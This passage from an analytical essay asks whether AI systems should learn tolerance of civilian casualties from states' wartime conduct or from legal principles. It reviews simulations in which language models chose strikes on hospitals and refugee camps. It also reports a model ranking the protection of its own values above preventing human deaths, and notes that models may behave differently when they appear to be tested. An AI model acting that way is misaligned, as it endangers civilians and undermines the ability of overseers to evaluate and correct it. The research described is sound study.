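Lawyers can use this method to find out what the law is, but not whether the law is right. One example is belligerent reprisals, which are attacks that would normally be illegal but that a state carries out to force an enemy to stop its own violations. Additional Protocol I bans reprisals against civilians, but the United States maintains that it keeps a right of reprisal in extreme cases, and Britain has not conceded an absolute customary ban. Völkerrechtsblog describes the ban's customary status as contested, although even these states have not openly carried out such reprisals for decades. It also reports that the Red Cross study presented the ban as customary, whereas Henckaerts, who co-wrote it, says contrary practice prevented the study from finding the Protocol's version customary.

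If the ban is not customary, a state that has not joined the Protocol might be able to kill civilians in reprisal without breaking customary law. That would not make the killing acceptable, or mean that an AI system should help plan the attack.

Under the Commission's conclusions, the practice that creates custom comes from states and sometimes from international organisations. Private individuals and armed groups cannot create it, although states may respond to what they do. If a family loses its home in a strike and its government does not protest, the family's objection has no direct weight in deciding what the law allows.

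## How much civilian harm do language models accept in tests?

International lawyers examine what states do and what they say separately before weighing the two. Developers don't make this separation when they train a language model, so treaties, military manuals, news reports of air strikes and war novels can all enter the training data together. Researchers can test which attacks a model will recommend, but tracing a recommendation back to one kind of text is much harder.

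### How current models acquire values

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, point out that the sources of this text reflect very different values, and that users of one source, the discussion site Reddit, are far from typical of the population. People or other AI systems then rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Some developers also publish principles, such as Claude's Constitution (Anthropic) and the Model Spec (OpenAI). According to Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, such principles often conflict or leave gaps, so the raters have a good deal of discretion.

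Stated norms and accounts of conduct both reach a model mainly as language. A model may learn about the strike on the Mosul bank from CENTCOM's press release, a monitor's entry and an argument about both. Such accounts often call an attack lawful or call it a massacre, so the evidence about conduct comes mixed with norms. Salvaggio (2026), in *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*, argues that models absorb the assumptions about war that a whole society shares, because their training text is full of them. That is plausible, but Salvaggio does not test it.

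### Ninety simulated crises

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure tolerance of civilian harm. In each simulation, copies of one model played six invented countries for 14 days, starting just after one of them, Oceana, had launched a surprise attack on its neighbour. Each day, every country could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen were peaceful or non-violent, such as peace talks, patrols and sanctions. The other 15 were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as ports and power stations, and five on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, split equally between settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

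Drinkall then gave each dual-use and civilian target a death score, modelled on the American casualty cut-offs. Each score was the average death toll of the three deadliest events recorded for that kind of target in a database of deaths in armed conflict between 2015 and 2024. A bridge scored 5, a railway station 30 and a residential city 221. A single event could account for most of a score. Hospitals scored 210 because the three attacks had killed 471, 100 and 60 people.

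| | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | 16.7% | About a third | 66.7% |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 14.8 | 16.8 | 17.4 |
| Average death score, days 1 to 4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| Average death score, days 10 to 14 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 37.4 |

Across all three models, the average score rose from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. The share of days with strikes on civilian targets rose from 2.5% to 25.3% between the same periods. The region made little difference.

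These results are worrying, especially since the models were told to treat their decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives. Even LLaMA 3.1 rarely chose a civilian target, given that a simulation had room for up to 252 actions besides messages, but an adviser that occasionally recommends bombing a hospital is dangerous.

The average covers only strikes on dual-use and civilian targets, so its rise to 27.7 does not mean that the models came to accept about 28 deaths per attack. A model that bombed only one hospital would score 210, while one that bombed 100 railway stations would score 30. The published descriptions of the actions contain no death figures, so the models apparently never saw the scores, which therefore can't measure their revealed tolerance. Drinkall uses the scores to compare models, not to estimate the deaths they would approve. Even this comparison is rough,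 since a refugee camp scores 86 in one of Drinkall's lists and 64 in another.

Most of the alarming choices also have little to do with proportionality. A deliberate attack on a refugee camp, for example, is illegal regardless of the military advantage. The dual-use strikes do involve proportionality, but the three models hardly differed on them.

The set-up may also have encouraged violence. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu could have done so, since 15 of its 30 actions were strikes. The prompts never mentioned the law of war, and they described Oceana as ready to escalate and dismissive of diplomacy. A model playing Oceana might order an attack because such a state plausibly would. Its choice would then be a prediction about how states behave, not a standard it applies when giving advice. Drinkall did not run the same game with human players, so we can't tell whether officers would have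 done better. All three models are now out of date.

### Legal compliance in newer models

Tests of more recent models have mostly measured whether they follow the law. The easiest tests ask a model to recognise the rule, like the multiple-choice question on proportionality in *ARMOR 2025*. For a harder test, *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models in January and February 2026 what to do. The scenarios included human shields, protected buildings close to military targets, and attacks that required a judgement of proportionality.

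Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 92.0% of the legal constraints that applied, GPT-5.4 Pro with 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 85.0%. Three large models that anyone can download scored between 75.6% and 82.2%, and three small ones that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total, followed by attacks on protected sites at 27%.

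Three experts in military law wrote a checklist for grading proportionality, based on past cases, that compared expected advantage with expected harm. Other experts might have written a different one, given how little the academics and officers in the earlier survey experiment agreed about what is excessive. Three of the nine models under test then applied the checklist and decided by majority vote. The scores are probably good enough to separate a model at 92% from one at 31%, but I would not rely on them to rank the top three.

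Li and colleagues attribute most violations to models failing to recognize that a legal constraint applied, because the models that named more constraints also broke fewer. That may be right, but the correlation doesn't establish the cause, since more capable models would probably do better at both tasks. Their experiment with compressed models is more informative. When they stored the small model Llama-3.2-3B at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision, which saves memory, its compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, although nobody had trained it to accept more civilian harm. A system that inferred values from the model's recommendations would conclude that the model had become more tolerant of civilian harm, which is the same mistake as reading a commander's errors as preferences.

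Refusals are no better as a guide. GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 declined 8.1%, yet Claude complied more often. The three commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, though the violence was similar. Models may also answer differently when a question looks like a safety test, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests.

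None of these results show how many civilian deaths a model would accept. A model could score 92% for compliance under a strict reading of "excessive" or a fairly loose one, depending on where the experts set the limit in their checklist.

### Civilian deaths and the decision to invade

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) directly varied the number of deaths in an experiment on whether to start a war, which is a different legal question from whether to carry out a strike. Chupilkin asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 whether to order an invasion in five scenarios, including a pre-emptive war and a humanitarian intervention. Each scenario varied seven details, each with two possible values, which gives 128 versions per scenario and 640 in all. Chupilkin ran every version 100 times.

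The average score was 34.9. High domestic support raised it by 25.6 points and a high chance of victory by 22.9. The four costs mattered much less:

| Detail | Lower value | Higher value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| International condemnation | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |
| Deaths among the invading forces | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss | 2% of GDP or less | 5% or more | −6.5 |
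| Civilian deaths in the invaded country | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |

Chupilkin finds it concerning that civilian deaths mattered least, but the two values for civilian deaths were much closer together than those for military deaths. If the model took each limit as the actual figure, 5,000 more civilian deaths lowered the score by 5.7 points and 9,000 more military deaths lowered it by 7.6. That is about 1.1 points per thousand civilians and 0.8 per thousand soldiers, so each civilian death would have counted slightly more than each military death. The larger effect of domestic support is harder to explain this way. Raising support from 25% to 65% had more than four times the effect of at least 5,000 additional civilian deaths.

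The costs mattered more when support and the chance of victory were both high. Chupilkin contrasts this with the common view that leaders with public backing worry less about costs. The pattern could also result from the scale, since a score already close to the bottom has little room to fall.

Chupilkin repeated the experiment with four other models, which newer ones have also since replaced. Support and victory were again the main influences in most of them. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became less willing to invade when victory was likely. Average willingness to invade ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so models that respond to similar considerations can still differ widely in how readily they choose war.

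### Trading lives between countries

In 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, reported that language models value lives differently depending on nationality, which the law forbids a commander to do. They showed models pairs of outcomes and made them answer only "A" or "B", asking about each pair 20 times and swapping the order in half of them. They then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the answers. To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve for each country:

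U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants for that country. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. If asked outright, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

The ratio of 10 to one may come from a small difference that the curve has magnified. In an invented example, a is the same for two countries and b differs by 0.46. If a is 1, about 1.6 lives in one country equal one life in the other. If a is 0.2, because the model's answers hardly depend on how many people are saved, the ratio is about 10. An extreme exchange rate can therefore result from this weak dependence on numbers as much as from a strong preference for one nationality. Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that utilities represent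 absolute prohibitions poorly, such as the ban on killing civilians deliberately.

Two studies from June 2026 help show how far the finding can be relied on. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found similarly consistent rankings in seven newer models, including rankings of lives saved by nationality and religion. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 94% of other choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. If the rankings worked like goals, a model should write better when the sponsor would fund an outcome it ranked highly. Judges who did not know which outcome would be funded preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the models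 were simply urged to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time.

So a ranking of lives need not motivate a model in other tasks. But this result is less reassuring for war than for most other uses, because a model advising on targeting might have to choose between two strikes that endanger different people. That choice is much closer to the forced choices in which the rankings appear than to writing essays for a prize.

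Trhlik and colleagues instead had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The broad order of the outcomes stayed almost the same across the five settings, but for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Rankings within the category of human life were among the least stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death there when it was writing the school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it had no writing task.

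Trhlik and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so they have not shown that its 10-to-one ratio would change. But a shift of that size would change the ratio to about four to one or 25 to one. They also did not determine whether the task changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the reader wants. Either way, a test with no surrounding task would be a poor guide to what the model would recommend inside a military planning system.

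### Stated and revealed preferences in models

Several researchers have compared the values that models endorse in the abstract with the choices they make in specific situations. Mahajan and colleagues show that the gap between the two depends heavily on which answers a model is allowed to give. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. They measured stated preferences by having the models compare two values directly, and revealed preferences by having them choose what to do in 3,000 written dilemmas. They then ranked the values both ways and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

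When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely. For Llama-3.1-405B it was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions. The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings, so only the firmer preferences remained, and those matched the choices in the dilemmas much better. When models could give neutral answers to the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some models then answered neutrally almost every time, which left few choices to rank.

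One could therefore use the same model to argue either that AI systems act on their stated values or that they ignore them. A neutral answer is often the right one in war, because, as critics of the proportionality surveys argued, a commander would usually need more information. A test that forces a yes or no answer would record a tolerance that the model may not consistently have.

Telling models their own stated rankings before the dilemmas did not reliably make their choices match those rankings, and in the Claude models it made the match worse. Mahajan and colleagues used general moral dilemmas, so this is only indirect evidence about targeting. But it suggests that just putting the proportionality rule in a model's instructions would not reliably make its recommendations follow the rule.

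The word "revealed" also means less here than it does for states. When a government bombs a bank, people die and the government faces the consequences. In these tests, both the principle and the choice are text that a model produces in answer to a question. Nobody can be hurt in Drinkall's simulations either, but they are closer to real conduct because each choice affects what happens next.

### Whether models learned their tolerance from states

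The tests suggest that a model can state a rule and still recommend something that breaks it. GPT-4o's implied ranking of nationalities conflicts with the answer it may give when asked directly, and even the best model in the legal compliance test broke some constraints.

These results don't establish that models picked up their tolerance from the way states fight. Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that larger models have similar utilities because their training text overlaps, but that text includes far more than accounts of war. A strike on a refugee camp in Drinkall's simulations could equally come from fiction, strategy games, the description of Oceana or a failure to think through the consequences. Chupilkin's results could reflect what political scientists have written about leaders as easily as what leaders have done.

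There is also some evidence that models are poor at inferring values from conduct. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine models a series of choices by an imaginary user in which a moral value always went together with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose the option that avoided harm, and that option was always written in formal language. The researchers then separated the two and asked which option the user would pick. The models followed the moral value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling them to look for the underlying value helped, but not enough to reach 50%.

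Similarly, a model given examples of a commander repeatedly waiting until night to spare office workers might learn that the commander likes night attacks, and recommend one on an apartment block full of sleeping families. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested had not strictly made an error, because the examples fitted both explanations equally well. Each prompt also contained at most 40 examples, which is very different from training on millions of documents. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that accounts of strikes would teach a model what commanders care about.

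To find out whether the conduct of states affects how much civilian harm a model tolerates, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes accounts of real strikes, then give both the same targeting decisions. They would need to state the expected deaths and the military gain in each case, and vary the two separately. None of these tests used this design.

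## Should an AI system give more weight to conduct or to stated principles?

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that language models do learn their tolerance of civilian harm from accounts of real strikes. Developers would then have to decide whether to train it out. Someone who thinks conduct is the better guide to human values would leave the tolerance in place, or adjust it only to match the record more closely, while someone who trusts stated principles more would train it out as a flaw absorbed from the data.

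### The case for conduct

Choices that require a sacrifice are harder to fake than statements, so international lawyers give more weight to conduct that goes against a state's interests. An AI system that infers human values could do the same.

The argument that conduct reveals values because it requires sacrifice works well when an army gives up a target to spare civilians. It works less well for strikes that kill civilians, because the victims bear most of the harm. An air force that kills 20 foreigners to destroy a weapons store loses a bomb, some fuel and perhaps some goodwill abroad. The deaths are a further loss to it only if it already cares about the victims or fears the consequences. Statements can also require sacrifice, as when a government ratifies a treaty that exposes its own generals to prosecution. A designer would therefore do better to weigh evidence by what the state gave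 up or risked than by whether it was an act or a statement.

Supporters of conduct can also point out that "excessive" means little until someone applies it to cases, as armies have had to do many times. A system does need cases, but it needs ones that someone has judged, and a bare list of strikes doesn't include those judgments. Similarly, a system that tried to learn what "reasonable speed" means from traffic cameras would only learn how fast people drive, speeders included.

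Developers already use judged examples to train language models. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the people who rate a model's answers mostly say which one is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they would personally enjoy. Their ratings are therefore examples of a standard. The equivalent for war would be a collection of strikes with verdicts from courts, military lawyers and people who have lived under bombing. It would have to include conflicting verdicts, because experts disagree so much about what counts as excessive civilian harm.

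Another argument for giving more weight to conduct is that diplomats write principles in peacetime and may not know what defence requires. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people have faced, which makes emergencies hard to model. Records of war would help fill that gap. A government that had promised never to endanger a civilian might discover that it could not keep the promise and also stop rockets fired from apartment blocks at its towns. It could then have good reason to revise the promise.

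The need for defence is an argument against an absolute ban on harming civilians. Negotiators in Geneva rejected such a ban, partly because armies would not have followed it, and the proportionality rule already makes room for defence. War teaches people, but it also frightens and enrages them, and a record of their decisions does not show which came from lessons learned and which from fear or anger. A government that believes experience has shown the rule to be too strict can argue openly for a different one.

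The last argument for giving more weight to conduct is that commanders would soon ignore an AI adviser that rejected nine out of ten strikes military lawyers would approve, or buy a more permissive one. The philosophers Dale and Saad (2024) argue more generally in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that even a perfectly safe design does no good if its drawbacks are too great for anyone to adopt it. They also acknowledge that doing nothing is not the safe default in some situations, including combat. If a system refused to recommend any strike on a rocket crew firing on a town, people in the town could die.

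This is a good reason not to demand what no army could do, but it doesn't justify copying what armies do now. The same reasoning would justify an adviser that approved everything if commanders wanted that. Norms can also be useful even when people often break them. *Alignment is social*, a paper on what AI researchers can learn from human societies, argues that societies align people through shared judgements of which behaviour is acceptable, not by giving everyone the same preferences. For example, shoplifting is common, but shopkeepers still call the police. Similarly, a commander can overrule a military lawyer, but has to do so knowing what the lawyer advised.

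### Russell on behaviour and malice

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is probably the best-known advocate of learning from human choices. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

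Russell (2022) does not clearly support giving conduct more weight than principles, because *If We Succeed* defines behaviour very broadly. The definition includes commands, requests, permissions, artefacts and social structures as well as choices and inaction, so signing a treaty or writing a military manual counts as behaviour. Russell also does not assume that choices always reveal what people want. When a chess player makes a move that leads to a forced loss, a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

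In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes Russell as saying that building values in directly is exactly the mistake to avoid, because values are so hard to get right and errors could be catastrophic. Russell proposes instead that machines learn to predict, for each person on Earth, which life that person would prefer. In war, this would give a very different result from learning values from strikes. The couple who lived next to the Mosul bank would each have their own model, and both would presumably have preferred to live. Russell's proposal therefore gives little support to learning values from the conduct of states, since that evidence leaves out the preferences of the people who were bombed.

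Counting everyone's preferences means counting cruel ones too. Suppose that bombing a village would give 1,000 people on the other side one point each of satisfaction from revenge, and would take 500 points from the villagers. A system that added up the points would favour the bombing. In the slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) proposes to "zero out" preferences for other people's suffering, such as sadism, and also pride and envy. If revenge belongs on that list, the system would ignore the 1,000 points and no longer favour the bombing.

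However, excluding these preferences is a moral judgement. It does not come from behaviour, since people who enjoy revenge reveal that preference in the same way as any other. Russell makes a similar judgement when he tells Gardels that if someone's religious belief requires killing another person, that person's right to life trumps the belief "every time". A participant in the online discussion *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil* drew the natural conclusion that, if law and ethics limit what a machine may learn from behaviour, then behaviour is one source of information among several and not the ultimate one.

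Others in the same discussion offered two replies. One was that people usually lie, steal and kill as a means to something else, so a machine could learn the underlying goal without adopting the method. That may fit the Mosul strike, where commanders wanted to destroy the cash and had no apparent wish to harm the neighbours, but it does not help with people who want their victims to suffer. The other reply was that people have preferences about their own preferences, so a machine could learn which ones they disown. But fanatics may be proud of their hatred. Althaus worries about such cases in *David Althaus's Shortform*, arguing that fanatical ideologies and malevolent personalities could produce a bad future even if researchers solved the technical problem of alignment.

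Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's gut feeling that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight, but two years later he still listed the preferences of "evil individuals" among the open research problems. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests filtering out human feedback that could encourage spite. But someone would have to decide what counts as spiteful, and people at war often describe their own side's revenge as justice.

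Even a perfect filter for malice would leave most of the problem in war, because most commanders who accept incidental deaths are probably not sadists. In the model M − λC, a commander who wants civilians dead has a negative λ. Removing the malice raises λ only to zero, and a commander who is indifferent to civilian deaths would still approve any strike that brought some military gain. Deciding how far above zero λ should be is harder than removing malice.

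### The case for stated principles

People sometimes condemn what they have done, and a system that learned only from their actions would miss this. According to Heath (1988), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's personal preferences from their moral ones, and thought we should base judgements about what is good for society only on the moral ones. A soldier may want above all to get home alive and still believe it is wrong to shell a village to improve the chances of that. If the soldier shells the village anyway, the act is evidence of the personal preference, but the soldier's stated principles are still evidence of the moral one.

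Propaganda distorts both stated principles and conduct. States can fake a moral preference, since expressing regret is easy and governments use the language of law as propaganda. A system should therefore give little weight to a statement that requires no sacrifice and that nobody can check. Conduct is affected too because, as Russell observes, culture and propaganda shape people's preferences to fit existing power structures. A conscript who has grown up hearing that the enemy are vermin may shoot more readily, and a system that learned from the shooting would absorb the propaganda's influence even if it had never read any propaganda.

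People's conduct also reflects their errors and how much power they have. The theorem about planners and goals explains why a system can't remove the errors using behaviour alone. Power is a separate problem. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, Gabriel notes that people with few opportunities often adapt by wanting less than they are entitled to. People in a town bombed for years may stop protesting because protest achieves nothing. A system that took their silence for acceptance would conclude that they mind being bombed less than other people do.

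Powerful actors also shape principles, as Gabriel shows with a review of 84 documents on AI ethics. The largest share came from private industry, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. The states that opposed the proportionality rule in Geneva were also unsuccessful, so the rule may be more permissive than the people most exposed to air strikes would have chosen.

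Supporters of principles often add that people's conduct does not show what they ought to do. Neither do their statements, but a principle is at least an attempt to answer the moral question. The negotiators in Geneva were asking how much harm an attacker may cause to civilians. The officers who planned the Mosul strike also had to consider this, but their main task was to destroy the money. The negotiators may have got the answer wrong, but critics can examine their reasons.

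That is possible because the treaty is public, whereas casualty cut-offs are usually classified. Public principles also make debate about AI easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people can negotiate over high-level requirements for a system without agreeing on every detail of how developers build and train it.

The drawback of stated principles is that they are vague. Gabriel asks whether the agreed terms in AI ethics codes are merely "placeholders" that hide serious disagreement. The word "excessive" in the proportionality rule is a good example. If a developer announced only that its targeting system followed the rule, the public would have almost nothing to contest. The developer would also need to publish the worked cases that taught the system what "excessive" means and any thresholds the system uses.

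### Preferences, informed preferences and values

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, compares revealed preferences with other things an AI system could follow, including informed preferences and values. A system that follows informed preferences does what a person would want if they were rational and had the relevant information. A system that follows values does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this.

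The differences matter a great deal in war. Suppose a commander wants to bomb a minor workshop where 12 civilians are sheltering in the basement, and that by society's values, 12 deaths would be excessive for this target.

| What the system follows | The commander would refuse if told about the civilians | The commander knows about the civilians and wants them dead |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preferences | Recommends the strike | Recommends the strike |
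| Informed preferences | Advises against it | Recommends the strike |
| Values | Advises against it | Advises against it |

Informed preferences correct the sort of mistake that apparently led to the Minab strike, but they can still be cruel. As Gabriel notes, the philosopher David Hume held that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal. Gabriel therefore favours principles that leave people free to direct a system within moral limits. A commander could, for instance, decide which lawful target mattered most, but not whether foreign civilians counted.

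This leaves open whose principles to use. Gabriel argues that designers should look for fair principles rather than the true moral theory, because reasonable people would still disagree even if someone found that theory. One approach is to look for principles that people with different outlooks already share, such as basic human rights. Another is to aggregate people's views, for example by voting. A third is the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be.

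People judging an air strike from behind a veil of ignorance have no reason to favour their own side, because they don't know which side they are on. Suppose that destroying a rocket store would kill five people living next to it, and that leaving it alone would let the rockets kill 15 people in a nearby town. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 20 would face a 25% risk of death if the strike went ahead and a 75% risk if it did not. That person would have a strong reason to allow the strike, whichever side the victims were on.

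The same arithmetic would favour deliberately killing five civilians to save 15, which the law forbids. Gabriel gives a similar warning about interests, that it could be wrong to scapegoat an innocent person even if this prevented wider violence. A system that used the veil to choose rules for war would therefore need a separate commitment to people's rights, or an argument that people behind the veil would insist on them.

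### Standards for a particular job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that AI should aim to satisfy preferences. They see preferences as useful evidence of the values, norms and reasons from which people construct them. They propose that each system should instead follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant might refuse a request to harm someone directly.

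The answer depends partly on the system's job. A system that forecasts what an enemy will bomb next should learn mainly from the enemy's conduct, however brutal. One that advises commanders on the law should learn mainly from treaties, judgments and legal practice. Recommending targets is more dangerous than either job, and the standards that armed forces already apply to it may be too permissive, so following them is not enough to justify a system's recommendations.

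Negotiation is also hardest where it is most needed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people can often live with disagreement by using separate systems, but acknowledge that this becomes dangerous when a system seriously harms others. Air strikes are an extreme case. The people harmed live in enemy territory, and no defence ministry is likely to buy a system that gives them a veto.

When real agreement is impossible, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that the parties would hypothetically accept. They also consider giving more say to the people most exposed to a harm, partly because those people tend to know more about it. For a targeting system, this could mean asking survivors of air strikes to help judge the training examples. They could tell developers about harms that the casualty formula omits, such as the loss of a home or years of fear.

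### Doubts about human preferences

Dale and Saad question whether AI should follow human preferences at all, arguing that humanity's moral record suggests this could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. That record is also a reason for caution about stated principles, because it includes laws that permitted slavery.

Their main concern is with arguments that some human values are unreliable because of how they evolved. They imagine someone who believes baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that a pill produced the belief. The belief could still be true, but the person no longer has good grounds for it. Some philosophers think natural selection worked like the pill for some of our values. Favouring one's own group, for example, could have helped our ancestors survive even if outsiders' lives mattered just as much.

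Dale and Saad suggest that designers might leave out people whose preferences come entirely from discredited beliefs about insiders and outsiders. That would cast doubt on much of the evidence about war. Surveys in which Americans put their own soldiers far ahead of foreign civilians would need correcting, and so would strike records if commanders shared the same bias.

But similar arguments could undermine the principles that protect civilians. Dale and Saad mention evolutionary arguments against retribution, which would discredit one motive for attacking civilians. They also mention arguments against moral theories based on strict duties, which could discredit the absolute ban on deliberately killing civilians. A system that accepted every such argument might conclude that bombing a city is justified. Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err towards changing their values too little in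 response to these arguments, because a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous. This policy is sensible for war, because a clever argument for dropping the ban is far more likely to be wrong than the ban is.

### What people would endorse on reflection

Conduct and stated principles may matter only as evidence of something else, either what people would endorse after careful reflection or what is actually right. On this view, a strike is evidence of people's values only to the extent that they would still defend it once they knew the facts, had calmed down and had listened to the survivors. A treaty is evidence to the extent that they would still sign it after similar reflection.

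This explains several earlier judgements better than a simple preference for conduct or principles would. The al-Jadidah strike is poor evidence that Americans accept 100 civilian deaths to kill two snipers, because the officer who approved it did not know about the civilians. The ban on deliberately killing civilians is strong evidence of people's values, since most endorse it in calm conditions, even though many abandon it when a survey offers only two options.

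*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops a version of this idea for AI. Its ideal is a set of principles that people with different values would endorse after fair deliberation. Real systems rarely have the time or information to work these out, so they would use approximations that need less of both and suit the situation. A planner with ten minutes to decide could follow a simple rule, such as never bombing a building that nobody has checked that week, provided that people deliberating fairly would have approved the rule in advance.

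Nobody can observe the result of ideal reflection, so developers could attribute their own opinions to a wiser humanity, and it would be hard to prove them wrong. People might also reflect carefully and still disagree, as the differences between left and right over acceptable civilian deaths suggest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard such ideals as too abstract to put into practice directly. The view is still useful to designers, who can ask of any piece of evidence whether the people who produced it would stand by it if they were better informed.

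### A norm that every state breaks

Suppose that every state at war sometimes broke the proportionality rule. A court following the *Nicaragua* reasoning would look at whether states still treated the breaches as breaches. In ethics, the answer depends on what makes a moral claim true, a question that philosophers call metaethical:

| View | What makes a moral norm correct | What it would mean if every state broke the norm |
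|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes | Nothing by itself, since every state could be acting wrongly |
| Constructivism, in a simple form | What people would settle on if they reflected on their moral views with full information | The breaches count against the norm only if people would still defend them after reflection |
| Quasi-realism | No independent facts, though people express attitudes by talking as if there were some | Someone who condemns the breaches can consistently go on condemning them |
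| Conventionalism | The attitudes a society actually has, as with etiquette | The norm survives while people condemn breaches and lapses if they stop |
| Scepticism about moral facts | Nothing | What matters is whether keeping the norm would serve people's purposes |

None of these views allows a designer to infer that something is acceptable merely because every state does it. Even under conventionalism, which comes closest, what is acceptable depends on what people condemn as well as on what they do. So a designer can reject the inference without first settling what morality is.

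Gabriel goes further, arguing that the metaethical debate has limited significance for AI because in practice a system has to follow someone's beliefs about value. Even if there were no moral facts, it could be prudent to follow a community's moral beliefs, since shared morality helps people cooperate. This seems right for a system whose designers fix its values in advance, but less convincing for one that updates its values over many years. If states kept killing civilians in disproportionate attacks and the public gradually stopped objecting, a system built to follow current attitudes would stop classing those attacks as wrong. A system built to look for moral truth, or for what people would endorse on reflection, would need a better reason than the public's silence to revise its judgment.

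## How could a learning system use both kinds of evidence?

A designer who wants a system to learn from both conduct and stated principles must decide what it should do when they conflict. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast, which is healthy, but almost always eats cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may really want to eat better but keep giving in to temptation. A method that learns only from her words will confidently infer that she wants toast, while one that learns only from her choices will confidently infer that she wants cake, so at least one of them will be wrong.

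The same doubt arises when a state's manuals call for sparing civilians but its aircraft regularly kill them. Researchers have published several methods that could address this doubt, though they didn't design them for air strikes.

### Averaging the two sources

The simplest design takes a weighted average of the estimates from the two sources. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state's strikes imply a λ of 1, meaning that one civilian death counts as much as one point of military gain, and that its statements imply a λ of 5. With equal weights, the system would use a λ of 3. For a target worth 12 points, it would then accept up to four civilian deaths, compared with 12 using only the strikes and two using only the statements.

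Combining the two kinds of evidence is mathematically straightforward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a system can treat many kinds of behaviour, from demonstrating a task to switching off a robot, as choices that reveal a goal. It could treat signing a treaty as another such choice.

Averaging has a mixed record in tests. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, and averaged what a system learned from each. In one simulated robot task, the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback. In another, it did no better than a typical single kind. All six kinds came from the same known goal, so averaging could cancel out their errors. A treaty and a strike may reflect the different goals of diplomats and commanders,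 in which case the average may not match anyone's goals.

Economists who combine what people say with what they do have faced a similar difficulty. According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), some have assumed limits on how far the two can differ. A system learning from a state at war would be trying to find out, in large part, how far they differ.

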